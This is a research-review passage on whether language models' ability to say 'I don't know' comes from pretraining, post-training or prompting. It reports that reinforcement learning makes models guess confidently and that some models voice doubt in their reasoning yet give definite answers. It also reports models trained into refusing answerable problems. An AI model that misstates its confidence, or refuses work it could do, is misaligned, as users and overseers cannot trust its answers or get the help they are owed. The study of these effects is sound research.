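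A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely on the questions where it is 70% confident, it has to start shifting probabilities at the first token. The adjustment is therefore easy only if the model can already estimate how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". It doesn't need to estimate whether "Paris" is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can estimate the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, provided the questions resemble its pretraining data. They would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, for example, which is built around common misconceptions.

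This is promising for the pretraining view because an abstention policy could use the estimates a model makes of its own answers before it gives them.

### Testing the condition with a small adapter

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their condition with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. If a small adapter can learn to predict the model's answers, the model presumably already contains most of what the prediction requires.

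They used five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. For each problem they sampled 50 answers from the base model, then trained the adapter to produce those answers straight from the question, whether or not they were correct. On 2,000 problems the adapter had not seen, they measured the gap between its predictions and the base model's actual distribution of answers. They did this for three styles of response: a word or phrase, a full sentence, and a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning first.

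This gave 15 combinations of model and style. Where the gap was small, the base model was well calibrated. The gap was large and calibration was poor for the chain-of-thought combinations and for the smallest model answering in sentences. This pattern matches the theory's prediction, but it comes from one family of models and one dataset. Most of the contrast is between chain-of-thought and direct answers, so some other difference between the two could also be responsible.

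The rest of the evidence is much broader. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of models with up to 72 billion parameters, on two sets each of maths problems and factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with a billion parameters or fewer.

More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, whereas in the two earlier studies calibration improved with size. One possible reason is that multiple-choice questions require a model to match letters to options, and small base models may do this badly even if their probabilities are otherwise good.

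### Why reinforcement learning and reasoning can break it

The theory applies to models trained with cross-entropy loss. Reinforcement learning instead maximizes expected reward. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, and the model can give one answer with a 70% chance of being right or another with a 30% chance. If it gives the first answer with probability q, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. The trained model would then give the first answer 50 times out of 50. Its semantic confidence would be 100%, but it would be right only 70% of the time.

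Many of the post-trained models in the experiments were overconfident in roughly this way. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with instruction tuning followed by direct preference optimization, a form of preference training. The last version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Their theory would suggest this result, because instruction tuning normally uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining.

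In earlier experiments with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally harmed calibration and that RLHF added little further harm. These results can be reconciled with the later work. The cross-entropy argument predicts calibration only on data like the training data, and a model that goes through a small set of instructions several times may fit that set at the expense of everything else. Consistent with this, the harm tended to grow with each pass through the data, and it was worse with machine-generated instructions than with more varied ones written by volunteers. RLHF may have added little harm because the experiment started from a model that instruction tuning had already damaged, and trained only a LoRA adapter, a method they found to limit the harm. The later work therefore doesn't rule out harm from instruction tuning, but it suggests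 that the harm depends on the loss and the data, rather than following automatically from turning a model into an assistant.

Chain-of-thought reasoning can make even a base model poorly calibrated. The model often can't predict its answer to a hard problem before working through it, so it starts without the estimate that the theory requires. On GSM8K, base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples gave a different one.

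This is compatible with Wang and Nalisnick's finding that several models abstained better after writing a caption or some reasoning, because the two experiments measure different things. Semantic calibration depends on how answers vary across many attempts, whereas a model deciding whether to reply "unknown" can use what it has already written, such as "the picture is mostly noise". Writing first could therefore easily make a model worse calibrated but better at abstaining.

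### Why a model with good probabilities still guesses

If base models' probabilities are so well calibrated, it seems strange that the assistants built from them guess so often. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing has different causes before and after post-training.

A calibrated base model has to make some errors. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already shown this for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other things it has learned. The newer paper extends the result to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know". Roughly, the error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

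A calibrated model can still make errors. For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3% and then produce one of them. This model is perfectly calibrated, but it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but might still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains made-up information. Developers who optimize for these rankings will therefore favour guessing. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in 2026, is titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

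This argument helps reconcile the pretraining view with the fact that some finished models guess. Such a model may still have a good uncertainty signal from pretraining but have learned in post-training not to use it. The argument is about incentives, though, and an experiment that trained the same base model under two scoring rules would make it more convincing.

Kalai and colleagues give a small example that fits their account. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond with a date only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement between the dates is a sign of uncertainty that anyone could have used by sampling the model several times, but the instruction did not get the model to abstain.

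### A calibrated model need never say "unknown"

The birthday example also raises an objection to this view. Because calibration is a property of probabilities, a calibrated model can still guess every time. Pretraining might therefore supply well-calibrated probabilities without supplying any abstention.

Seeing people write "I don't know" in pretraining may not help a base model much in learning when to abstain. In Kalai and colleagues' formal model of arbitrary facts, each question in the training text is followed by its correct answer with some probability, and otherwise by "I don't know". A base model that matches this text will say "I don't know" about as often as the writers did, which reflects gaps in their knowledge rather than the model's own, on which abstention should depend.

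Other results from Kadavath and colleagues strengthen the objection. When they replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell. Even their largest model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it 20 worked examples didn't help. "None of the above" is very close to what "unknown" meant in Wang and Nalisnick's test with misfit pictures. Kadavath and colleagues also asked the models whether their own answers were true or false. Without worked examples, the probability of "true" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.

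The experiments on semantic calibration don't fill this gap. Every prompt contained five worked examples, so none of them was zero-shot. The researchers also calculated the confidence score themselves, by counting 50 answers. No base model had to report its confidence or act on it.

Someone who credits pretraining can reply that the important thing is the signal, which is available inside the model as well as to an outsider with 50 samples. The adapter test supports this for direct answers to maths problems. Kadavath and colleagues found something similar when they trained models to predict whether the models would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, then added an extra output to the model and trained the model to predict the share of answers that were right.

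They scored these predictions by AUROC, the probability that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't, where chance is 0.5. After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of story completion. The transfer to arithmetic is hard to explain unless the base model already had some general information about which questions it could answer.

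A model that predicts its own successes could have learned only which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability with different pretraining data, and found each somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The effect was small, so general difficulty probably explains a good part of the models' predictive accuracy. Recognizing general difficulty may be enough for abstention, since a picture too blurred for anyone to classify is also too blurred for the model.

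I think this reply supports the claim about the signal but not the rest of the view. The adapter and the added output both needed training, so neither shows that a base model would use its signal to answer "unknown" in response to an instruction.

### The evidence comes from text

The other serious objection is that trivia and maths problems are very different from damaged photographs, but the cross-entropy argument does not depend on the question being in words. A multimodal model learns to predict text that accompanies images, and correcting its overconfidence about blurry images lowers its loss in the same way. Kalai and colleagues allow for multimodal inputs in their definition of a base model, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect some version of their result to hold for any model trained to maximize the likelihood of its data.

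The loss also doesn't depend on the source of the uncertainty. If a model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right, giving it 40% confidence minimizes the expected loss, whether the picture is noisy or shows an unfamiliar beetle. So the same incentive applies, in principle, to unclear images.

Some older image classifiers are severely overconfident, which makes them look like a counterexample. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference between these classifiers and language models to training practice. In their account, classifier developers care about accuracy and often keep training after the loss on new data has begun to rise, while language model developers watch that loss and stop before it rises. If this explanation is right, working with images does not itself cause the overconfidence.

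However, a multimodal model could easily fail to meet the theory's conditions. The test images have to resemble the pretraining data, from which developers remove some corrupted images. The galaxy images on which Wang and Nalisnick's models failed may not meet this condition either, although those models were post-trained and so fall outside the theory anyway. The model must also be able to estimate, before it answers, how likely its answer is. With images, that depends on whether the encoder preserves the information that a picture is unclear. If the encoder turns a smudge into the same vectors as a sharp photograph of a frog, the language model can't learn to treat them differently. The text experiments can't show whether real encoders preserve this information, so testing whether the theory extends to images requires measuring multimodal models before and after instruction tuning.

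## The view that later training supplies the ability

A model can have a good uncertainty signal and still never reply "unknown". Declining to answer is a way of responding, and developers teach models how to respond mainly in post-training. A base model's training text does little to teach it to decline, because people who write out questions and answers tend to leave out the questions they can't answer. On this view, pretraining may supply useful information, but a model becomes able to abstain only when later training teaches it how.

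Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, which zero-shot abstention requires. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), a text-only study, describes a prompt that tells a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. It warns that the prompt may work poorly on pretrained models that can't follow instructions.

If this view is right, abstention should change when post-training changes and pretraining stays the same. Several experiments, most on text-only models, have tested this. Abstention did change, often greatly, but some kinds of post-training reduced it.

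### One base model at several stages

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested text-only models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions fall into six scenarios: nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the answer may have changed since training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the user's intent is unclear, or the context lacks necessary information. They made some questions of the last kind by taking maths problems and deleting everything before the final question.

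To study post-training, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, a family of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Tülu's developers released a copy of the model after each of three successive stages: instruction tuning, direct preference optimization, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model when an automatic check confirms its answer, for example on a maths problem. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the Instruct models that Meta made from the same base models. The table shows average abstention recall and average accuracy on answerable questions.

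| Model | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Tülu 3 after instruction tuning | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Tülu 3 after preference training | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

At 70B, the first two stages raised recall by 18 percentage points. At 8B, average recall barely changed after instruction tuning because two opposite changes offset each other. Recall tended to rise in most scenarios but dropped sharply on questions with missing context, which account for 12 of the benchmark's 30 sets of questions. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that Tülu's training data may contain few prompts of this kind. If so, the drop supports the post-training view as much as the gains do, since the model learned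 to abstain only on the kinds of questions for which its training data demonstrated abstention.

Meta's 70B Instruct model helps test whether the pattern is specific to Tülu. After several rounds of instruction tuning and preference training, its recall was 15 points higher than the base model's. As with Tülu, subjective questions and questions with missing context remained difficult.

The best single comparison for this view may be between two 8B models, Meta's Instruct model and the final Tülu model, which have the same pretraining but differ in recall by 15 points. Increasing model size, which lets a model learn more in pretraining, had much less effect. Meta's Instruct models scored 0.66 at 8B, 0.64 at 70B and 0.68 at 405B.

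Some of Tülu's gain may come from training on similar questions. Seven of the 30 sets come from a collection called CoCoNot, and Tülu's post-training data included CoCoNot's training examples. The gain is therefore a poor guide to how Tülu would handle unfamiliar kinds of question, though the overlap hardly counts against the view that models learn abstention from examples.

The base models' scores are harder to reconcile with this view, because a recall of 0.44 or 0.49 without any post-training suggests that pretraining alone produces a fair amount of abstention. However, another language model judged which responses counted as abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues checked its judgments against human labels only for responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and found 88% agreement. The judge may have been less accurate on base models, whose replies can drift into vague text that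 looks like hedging.

The main tests also did not instruct the models to abstain, so they measured how often a model declines unprompted. Wang and Nalisnick, by contrast, explicitly allowed their models to return "unknown".

### Training an assistant and training it to abstain

An older text-only experiment, *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023), did ask models to give either an answer or an "unknown" phrase. It compared Llama base models with their chat versions on questions with known and unknown answers. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

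| Model | Before abstention training | After abstention training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B base | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama 7B chat | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Llama 13B base | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Llama 13B chat | 0.49 | 0.69 |

Before fine-tuning on examples of abstention, the chat models were no better than the base models at following the instruction to abstain when appropriate. The fine-tuning improved three of the four models considerably. These early models, at least, needed training in abstention itself as well as training as assistants.

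The training examples also have to suit the model. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), another text-only study, argues that fine-tuning a model on facts it rarely or never saw in pretraining teaches it to answer whether or not it knows. The study's method estimates how well the model knows each fact, weights the examples accordingly, and trains the model to say "I don't know" where it lacks knowledge. Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, and the model expressed uncertainty better on questions whose answers it didn't know. Good abstention training therefore depends on what the model learned in pretraining, even if pretraining didn't teach it to abstain.

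### Reinforcement learning can remove abstention

In the Tülu results, average recall fell by two points at 8B and one point at 70B after RLVR. Kirichenko and colleagues call this a surprising degradation, but a drop this small could easily be noise, since there was only one training run at each size and the judge was imperfect.

They found that recall dropped much more in models fine-tuned for reasoning. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had a recall of 0.46, compared with 0.66 for the Instruct model it started from. For s1.1, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 32B, recall was 0.43, compared with 0.71. Both reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions than the models they came from, but they were worse at abstaining, even on maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on.

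A likely cause is the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe, which in this case is built into the training reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on four text-only models, two of them base models. They trained each model by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems, all answerable. A correct answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0.

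They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. Another model had made these, for example by deleting a key fact or making a condition vague. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned the point. The table shows how often the trained models declined to answer a separate set of unanswerable maths problems.

| Starting model | Trained on answerable problems only | With 10% unanswerable |
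|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 0% | 4% |

The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After standard training they almost never did, so the instruction wasn't enough. With the same pretraining and prompt, changing a tenth of the training problems moved the 7B base model from nearly always guessing to usually declining to answer.

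Accuracy fell modestly, by at most five points on grade-school maths problems and by three to ten points on a harder set of 40 competition problems.

Shi and colleagues also report that the training carried over from maths to factual questions. On a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, the 7B base model refused 94% with the mixed training and 1% without it. But their answerable test questions were nearly all mathematical, so a model that had learned to decline anything other than a solvable maths problem could have scored just as well.

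### The size of the penalty

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, held the training problems fixed and changed only the penalty for a wrong answer. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small text-only model, and trained it on grade-school maths problems. The prompt allowed it to answer "I don't know" if it wasn't sure. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −λ.

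Under this scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The model began with an accuracy of about 70% on the problems it answered, so answering and abstaining would score equally on average at a penalty λ of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. Bottman and Oblomkov tried penalties above and below that value. Before the training, the model abstained on 2% of the held-out problems.

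| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstention after 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

The model went from answering almost everything with the smallest penalty to answering almost nothing with the largest. Every run started from the same weights, so the difference comes entirely from post-training.

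The run with a penalty of 2.9 looks like an exception, because the model kept answering even though it began below the accuracy at which answering earns more reward than abstaining. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that training also made the model better at maths. Its accuracy on the problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, which was high enough to make answering the better choice.

Under the largest penalty, the trained model abstained even on the problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. A model that judged each problem separately would have answered only the problems it was at least 90% sure of. The trained model had become extremely cautious without becoming good at choosing when to abstain.

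The training method helps explain this. For each problem, the model produced eight replies, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the eight. On a problem the model solves 70% of the time, an answer scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 9.4, or about −2.1, on average, so "I don't know" usually beats the average. On a problem the model always solves, all eight replies score 1 and none beats the average, so training on that problem doesn't reinforce answering. Harder problems do reinforce "I don't know", and because this changes weights the model uses for every problem, the model can start saying it on easy problems too.

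With a penalty of 2.9, the model became somewhat selective. It abstained on 11% of the problems that the original model had solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the rest.

The experiments are small, with one or two runs per penalty and no unanswerable problems. Still, together with Shi and colleagues' results, they provide much of the experimental support that Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives lacked. How often a model says "I don't know" depends heavily on whether post-training rewards that answer.

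### Had the tested models practised abstaining?

Models that abstain zero-shot may do so because they were trained to abstain during post-training. Llama 3's text post-training included some abstention training, and its image version used the instruction-tuned language model. If Meta built Llama 3.2 11B the same way, one of the six models in Wang and Nalisnick's experiment had already been trained to abstain on text.

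Training Llama 3.2 to abstain on factual questions doesn't seem to have helped it much with images. It had the lowest recall of the six models in both of Wang and Nalisnick's anomaly tests. The training may not transfer to images, or the later visual training may have weakened its effect. The comparison isn't enough to tell which, because the six models differ in many other ways.

Later training could also have included practice on images, since *UNK-VQA* and other sets of unanswerable questions about images were public before the developers released any of these six models. But crediting or ruling out such practice for a particular model requires knowing whether its developer used these sets.

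### Abstention training on images

Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, directly tested the effect of such training on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small multimodal model. The questions were multiple choice, with "none of the above" among the options. Some were unanswerable because the right option was missing, the options didn't fit the question, or the picture was unrelated to the question.

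Zhang first fine-tuned the model on 677 answerable questions, then fine-tuned that version on 1,354 questions, half of them unanswerable. He tested each version on more than 10,000 other questions.

| Version | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.4% | 86.7% |
| After training on answers only | 54.6% | 87.2% |
| After training that included abstention | 87.5% | 85.3% |

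Training on answers alone slightly reduced abstention, while training that included unanswerable questions raised it by 33 points. The model trained with unanswerable questions no longer correctly answered 140 questions that it had previously got right, but it corrected 33 earlier errors.

The improvement carried over to new pictures. On a separate set of questions about diagrams, correct abstention rose from about 22% before the abstention training to about 71% after, while accuracy on answerable questions was almost unchanged. But the new questions were unanswerable for the same three reasons as the old ones, and neither set included blurred or noisy photographs.

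Zhang uses "base model" to mean only that the model had not yet had his fine-tuning. At that point it already abstained correctly on more than half of the unanswerable questions, but this experiment can't show whether it learned this in pretraining or in the developer's post-training.

### Creating a signal or exposing one

Defenders of the pretraining view can accept nearly all of these results and reply that post-training only determines whether a model acts on a signal it already has. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun et al., 2023) takes roughly this position. It tested 20 text-only models and concluded that they have an "intrinsic capacity for self-knowledge" that instruction tuning can enhance.

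Zhang used only 677 unanswerable questions, which gives this reply some support. A model with no relevant information to begin with is unlikely to learn from so few examples how to detect a mismatch between a picture and a question. The training much more likely taught the model how to respond when it detected one.

Zhang's main method provides more direct evidence. He left the answer-trained model unchanged and fitted a probe to the scores it gave every possible first token of its reply. When the probe classified a question as unanswerable, the program replaced the model's answer with "none of the above". At a cautious setting, this raised correct abstention from 54.6% to 74.1% and lost only eight correct answers out of roughly 4,900. The model's output therefore contained information about which questions were unanswerable before any of his abstention training, but the model used it poorly.

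Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar gap in the reasoning models they tested. The models often expressed doubt about a question in their written reasoning but gave definite final answers.

Bottman and Oblomkov looked for such a gap after reinforcement learning, in a separate experiment from the one with maths problems. They gave a text-only model logic puzzles that asked whether a statement followed from a list of facts and rules. Under some rewards, the model ended up claiming that nearly every statement followed. But when given one puzzle where the statement followed and one where it didn't, a probe fitted before the training still scored them in the right order 92% to 99% of the time. They also cite a 2026 study, *Fine-tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, as finding that supervised fine-tuning can similarly damage a model's expression of "I don't know" while leaving the information readable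 inside the model.

These results show that post-training can remove the behaviour without erasing the information, but not that the information came from pretraining. The probe experiments used models that had already been instruction-tuned or otherwise fine-tuned, which could have created or sharpened the signal. The probes also had to be trained, as did the adapter and the added output in the calibration experiments.

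Comparing versions of one base model can show what caused their differences, but not the source of what they share. All the Tülu versions inherited whatever Llama 3.1 learned in pretraining, so the comparison would look much the same whether that learning was essential or irrelevant. To measure its importance, researchers would have to vary the pretraining and keep the post-training fixed.

Shi and colleagues' results contain a rough version of that comparison. They trained two base models on the same mixture of answerable and unanswerable problems, and the 7B model learned to decline 81% of the unanswerable ones, while the 1.5B model learned to decline only 4%. Successful post-training clearly depended on something the smaller model lacked. That might have been an uncertainty signal from pretraining, but the models also differed in size, and the smaller one was specialized for maths.

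## The view that the instruction produces the behaviour

An instruction changes a model's input but not the weights it learned in training. If researchers keep the model, the image and the question the same and vary only the instruction, any consistent change in abstention must come from the instruction. In several experiments, the change was very large. A prompted abstention score therefore measures how readily a model follows the instruction as well as how uncertain it is.

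The strong form of this view is that the instruction creates the whole ability to abstain, and earlier training supplies only a general ability to follow instructions. A weaker form is that the instruction sets the abstention policy, but the model must already have an uncertainty signal for the policy to use. The evidence for the weaker form is much better.

### Seven prompts for the same 900 questions

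Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, ran the most direct test on images. They took 900 questions about 176 images from MoHoBench, a benchmark of questions that the accompanying picture can't settle. Some depend on missing context, some have a false premise, some ask for a subjective or philosophical judgement, and some are too vague. Each question appeared either alone or with one of three instructions:

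- an evidence-aware instruction to refuse if the image lacks enough evidence or the answer is uncertain;
- a safety instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones normally;
- a general instruction to refuse if the request "should not be answered", with no hint about what would make it so.

Suresh and colleagues placed each instruction either before or after the question, which made seven prompts in all. The table shows the percentage of the 900 questions that each model refused.

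| Instruction | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 26.6 | 34.7 |
| Evidence-aware, before question | 40.9 | 65.4 | 65.0 |
| Evidence-aware, after question | 33.3 | 57.3 | 79.9 |
| Safety, before question | 27.1 | 32.9 | 33.1 |
| Safety, after question | 24.2 | 26.8 | 32.3 |
| General, before question | 55.3 | 57.4 | 56.2 |
| General, after question | 47.0 | 45.0 | 62.0 |

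The evidence-aware instruction raised refusal by 27.0, 38.9 and 30.3 percentage points when placed before the question. The safety instruction, deliberately mismatched to the harmless questions, changed refusal by between −2.3 and +13.2 points, and three of its six effects were not clearly different from zero. So the increases depend on what the instruction means, not just on the extra text.

The prompt also affects how the models compare. With no instruction, Qwen2.5-VL refused two and a half times as often as the smaller InternVL3 model. With the general instruction before the question, all three models' refusal rates were within about two points. Moving the evidence-aware instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusal by about 8 points in both InternVL3 models and raised it by 14.9 points in Qwen2.5-VL. A ranking of these models based on a single prompt would therefore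 partly reflect how each one responds to that prompt.

Some of the largest increases in refusals came on the subjective and philosophical questions. InternVL3-8B refused 2.6% of them with no instruction and 51.8% with the evidence-aware instruction before the question. No photograph can settle a philosophical question, so whether to offer an opinion is mostly a matter of policy. But Qwen2.5-VL refused 71.3% of the false-premise questions with no instruction, which is some evidence against the strong form of the view.

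### Reasons and reversals

Suresh and colleagues had another language model label each reply, because a refusal doesn't show that a model noticed the missing evidence. The labelling model counted hedged answers as attempted answers. It labelled a refusal as evidence-based if it cited a problem with the picture or the question, as a safety refusal if it cited harm, and as generic if it gave neither reason.

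The safety instruction almost never produced refusals on safety grounds, with at most 22 in any set of 900 replies. InternVL3-2B still refused 13.2 percentage points more often when this instruction came before the question, usually citing a lack of evidence or giving no reason. Perhaps any mention of refusing made this small model more likely to refuse.

The general instruction is more informative because the models had to supply their own reasons. When it came before the question, 67% to 78% of the refusals cited a problem with the evidence, which suggests that the models had detected one. However, "the image doesn't show enough" is also the obvious reason to give for refusing a question about an image, whether or not the model detected a problem.

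If a model had a fixed uncertainty score for each question and an instruction only set the threshold for refusing, a stricter instruction could turn answers into refusals but never the reverse. The evidence-aware instruction, placed before the question, came close to this pattern. In the three models, it turned 256, 356 and 293 answers into refusals, and only 13, 6 and 20 refusals into answers.

The safety instruction did not fit the pattern. When placed before the question, it lowered Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate by just 1.6 points, the net result of 57 new refusals and 71 new answers. Moving an instruction without rewording it also switched 13.7% to 23.6% of replies between answering and refusing. Random variation could explain some of this, but the prompt probably also affects which questions a model treats as doubtful.

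### An extra option can be enough

The text-only experiments in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* suggest that a model may abstain even without an instruction to do so. The researchers gave three commercial models logic puzzles that list facts and ask whether a conclusion is true or false. One prompt offered "True" and "False" as answers, and the other added "Unknown". Every puzzle in the main test had a definite answer, but with the added option the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy dropped by 19.8 points. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on the harder set of puzzles fell from 61.9% to 23.2%.

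The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose these words almost as often, with rates differing by at most 6.2 points. By contrast, adding "Unknown" as a fifth option to ordinary four-option multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. The researchers take the random-word result as a sign of imitation rather than real uncertainty.

But the random words do not rule out real uncertainty. One model wrote that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". That looks more like an uncertain model using the only available way to express its uncertainty than a reaction to the mere presence of a third option.

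To check whether the models could have answered, the researchers removed the extra option and reran the puzzles on which the models had abstained. Average accuracy was about 66%, against 50% for guessing. If we assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the models knew the answers to about 32% of these puzzles, since 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. On that assumption, the other two-thirds of the abstentions reflected real uncertainty.

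A different assumption is even more favourable to the models. If a model was about 66% confident on every one of these puzzles, abstaining was the better choice whenever the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about twice the reward for a right one.

The claim that the models' middle layers still hold the correct answer is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred this rather than reading "True" or "False" from those layers. When they used a classifier to read conclusions from the models' written reasoning on the puzzles where the models abstained, it found the correct conclusion in 40.6% of cases and the opposite in 37.4%, which is statistically no better than an even split.

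### Telling the cases apart

The main reply to the strong form of the view is that an instruction can't make abstention selective unless the model can already tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Suresh and colleagues had no matched answerable questions, so the increases they found could have been indiscriminate. The logic-puzzle experiment included both kinds. The models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of the puzzles where it was correct, compared with 34.5% of those with a definite answer. The extra option caused many unnecessary abstentions, but the models were still selective in choosing it.

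*Knowing When Not to Answer* provides the better test for images. Its benchmark, MM-AQA, contains 1,137 answerable questions and 942 unanswerable ones. The researchers made the unanswerable questions by altering ordinary questions from two benchmarks, one of university-level exams and one of long documents. They masked or blurred images, hid pages, rewrote questions and added contradictions.

The standard prompt allowed models to abstain but did not press them to consider it. The "extreme" prompt added graded pressure and explicit consequences for wrong answers. The table shows how often the models abstained under each prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the overall abstention rates in the paper.

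| Model and questions | Unanswerable, standard | Unanswerable, extreme | Answerable, standard | Answerable, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, exam | 1.2% | 41.7% | about 0% | about 5% |
| GPT-5, exam | 4.9% | 37.2% | about 1% | about 11% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, exam | 4.0% | 18.2% | about 1% | about 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | 17.0% | 71.2% | about 2% | about 9% |
| GPT-5, documents | 2.0% | 53.5% | under 1% | about 7% |
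| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, documents | 3.6% | 37.9% | about 1% | about 7% |

On the exam questions, the stronger prompt took Sonnet 4.5 from almost never abstaining to abstaining on more than 41% of the unanswerable questions and about 5% of the answerable ones. The gap between the two abstention rates widened in every row, and no model's accuracy on answerable questions fell by more than 6.5 points. The models must have had some way to tell the two kinds of question apart, because a general shift towards caution, which is how *Dr. No* explained its own results, can't account for this pattern.

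High abstention recall alone would not have shown this. The researchers also tested a system in which Sonnet 4.5 answered and a verifier agent could replace its answer with "I don't know". Under the standard prompt, the system abstained on 82.9% of the unanswerable exam questions. But the reported rates imply that it also abstained on about half of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 60.7% to 38.2%.

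The researchers' filtering of the questions may have made the models look more selective. Two multimodal models checked each altered question, and the researchers rejected it if both gave a justified answer. These models came from the same family as those in the later tests, a circularity that the researchers acknowledge. The filter therefore favoured questions that such models could recognize as unanswerable when asked. The researchers did have people check a sample of 200 questions from each of the two sets.

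The instruction also worked better on some types of question than others. With the extreme prompt and step-by-step reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 78.5% of exam questions rewritten to ask for unavailable information, 43.3% of questions with blurred, very dark or obstructed images, and 26.2% of questions with masked or cropped images. A model can often detect a flawed question from the words alone. The lower figures for damaged images suggest that the same instruction is less effective when the model has to find the problem in the picture.

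### Suppressed, or not yet computed

MM-AQA concludes that the models suppress uncertainty signals they already have. The same results could also occur if the models don't check whether the evidence is sufficient until an instruction prompts them to. In that case, the instruction helps to create the signal.

Some other MM-AQA results fit both explanations. In one condition, models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or below as abstentions. By this measure, GPT-5 abstained on 39.0% of the unanswerable exam questions with the standard prompt, close to its 37.2% under the extreme prompt. A signal for abstaining was therefore available without any threat of consequences, but a request for a confidence rating is also an instruction to assess the answer.

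Another prompt had Sonnet 4.5 reason about whether the evidence was available before answering. The model then abstained on 62.8% of the unanswerable exam questions and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right, both higher than with the extreme prompt. On documents, the same prompt raised abstention to 82.8%, but accuracy was only 46.4%. Like the results from the caption-first prompts in Wang and Nalisnick's experiment, this suggests that some prompts help a model recognise its uncertainty as well as allowing it to express it.

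Looking inside a model before it receives any instruction should help to separate the two explanations. Suresh and colleagues did this in four steps:

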